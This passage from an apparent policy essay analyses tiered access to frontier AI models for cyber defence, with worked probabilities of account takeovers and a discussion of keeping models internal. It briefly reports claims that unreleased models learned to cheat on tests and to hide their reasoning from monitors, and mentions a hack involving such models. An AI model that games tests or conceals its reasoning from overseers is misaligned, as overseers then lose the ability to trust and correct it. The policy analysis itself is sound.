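| 2. AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers, businesses | Registration, identity checks and monitoring, which tighten as capability rises |
| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations | No public weights; full logging; access that the operator can withdraw |

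Four measures each assign a system to a tier, and the highest result counts:

*T = max(T*<sub>C</sub>*, T*<sub>A</sub>*, T*<sub>D</sub>*, T*<sub>S</sub>*)*

*C* is capability, *A* is how independently the system acts, *D* is how serious mistakes would be in its field, and *S* covers its purpose and safety record. A homework tutor that could also write browser exploits would go into tier 3 despite its innocent purpose. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, which would give the companies less power to choose defenders.

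The model also caps how widely people may use a system. The cap falls as capability, autonomy or the stakes increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. But the formula has no numbers, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide between 25 accounts and 5,000. The formula treats wider access as weaker control and has no term for attacks that succeed because a defender lacked access. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that weights sometimes leak.

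### Twenty-five accounts or 5,000

Anthropic's highest tier allows each organisation 25 users. If each of 25 accounts has a 0.5% chance per year of being taken over, independently of the others, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁵, or about 12%. Attackers will probably try harder to get into rare and powerful accounts, and if that raises the risk to 5% each, the chance of at least one takeover rises to about 72%. A broad programme with 5,000 accounts at 0.5% each would have about 25 takeovers a year on average.

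| | 25 accounts at 0.5% | 25 accounts at 5% | 5,000 accounts at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one takeover | 12% | 72% | Almost 100% |
| Expected takeovers per year | 0.125 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Harm per theft needed to match the broad programme, if harm adds up | 200 times as much | 20 times as much | – |
| The same, if the first theft does all the harm | 8.5 times as much | 1.4 times as much | – |

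When the harms from separate thefts add up, a narrow tier can be worse than a broad one only if each account stolen from it does much more harm, somewhere between 20 and 200 times as much in this example. The last row covers the case where the first thief writes exploits and sells them to everyone who wants them. Further thefts then add little, so a narrow tier that attracts determined attackers is hardly safer than a broad one.

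A stolen account from a narrow tier might well do more harm than one from a broad tier. The narrow tier may permit more, as Specialized Access does with tests on power grids. Exploits developed with the account may also work on more victims and for longer, because fewer defenders have had the chance to find the same flaws. But a provider can watch 25 accounts much more closely. At the 1% daily rate assumed earlier, staff would investigate one false alarm every four days, compared with 50 a day for 5,000 accounts.

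The top tier may be broad in practice. Project Glasswing had about 200 members in the summer, and they are now moving into Specialized Access. If each member filled its 25 places, the tier would have 5,000 users. If each user's account had a 5% annual risk of takeover, that would mean about 250 takeovers a year, all of accounts with the fewest restrictions Anthropic offers. Limiting the number of organisations does little to prevent theft unless Anthropic also limits the number of users.

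Theft is also only part of the total risk. Suppose 5,000 organisations each want one account, and an account would cut each one's yearly chance of a serious break-in from 2% to 1.5%. If only 25 of them get one, the other 4,975 will suffer about 25 more break-ins a year than they would have with access. Broad access would cause about 25 more account takeovers, so both policies would lead to about the same number of break-ins if each stolen account led to one more. The French-speaking activist's 14 or more break-ins suggest that a thief could do far more damage than that. But those break-ins needed only ordinary Claude models, and only break-ins that need a privileged account should count here.

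The case for broad access gets stronger as free models catch up and stolen accounts lose their value. A developer therefore has the most reason to keep its group of trusted accounts small in the first weeks after a release, and more reason to expand it later.

### Keeping the model inside the company

A company that doesn't give customers access to a model has no customer accounts that could be compromised. Anthropic already keeps some models to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that the company used heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release.

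Some staff want this to become normal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could safely release the strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models entirely. The sources worried mainly about losing control of the models, which had reportedly learned to cheat on tests and to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. They discussed stolen accounts much less.

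Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic makes money by releasing models, so it has an interest in saying this, but the incidents support it. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An internal-only policy wouldn't have prevented that hack.

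Keeping the model inside the company wouldn't eliminate theft. The weights would still be on the company's servers, and employees would need accounts. If 2,000 employees used the model and each account had a 0.5% annual risk of takeover, the company should expect ten takeovers a year. Outside testers would probably need access too, and the people who got into Mythos Preview in April got in through an outside tester.

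Keeping a model internal makes most sense when the model itself is the danger, because customers can't set loose a model they don't have. It makes much less sense as a defence against hackers if other developers are only a few months behind, because attackers would get those developers' models anyway and defenders would have lost time they could have spent fixing their software. Mills mentions a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and sell products built on them. Claude Security already works much this way for finding and fixing flaws.
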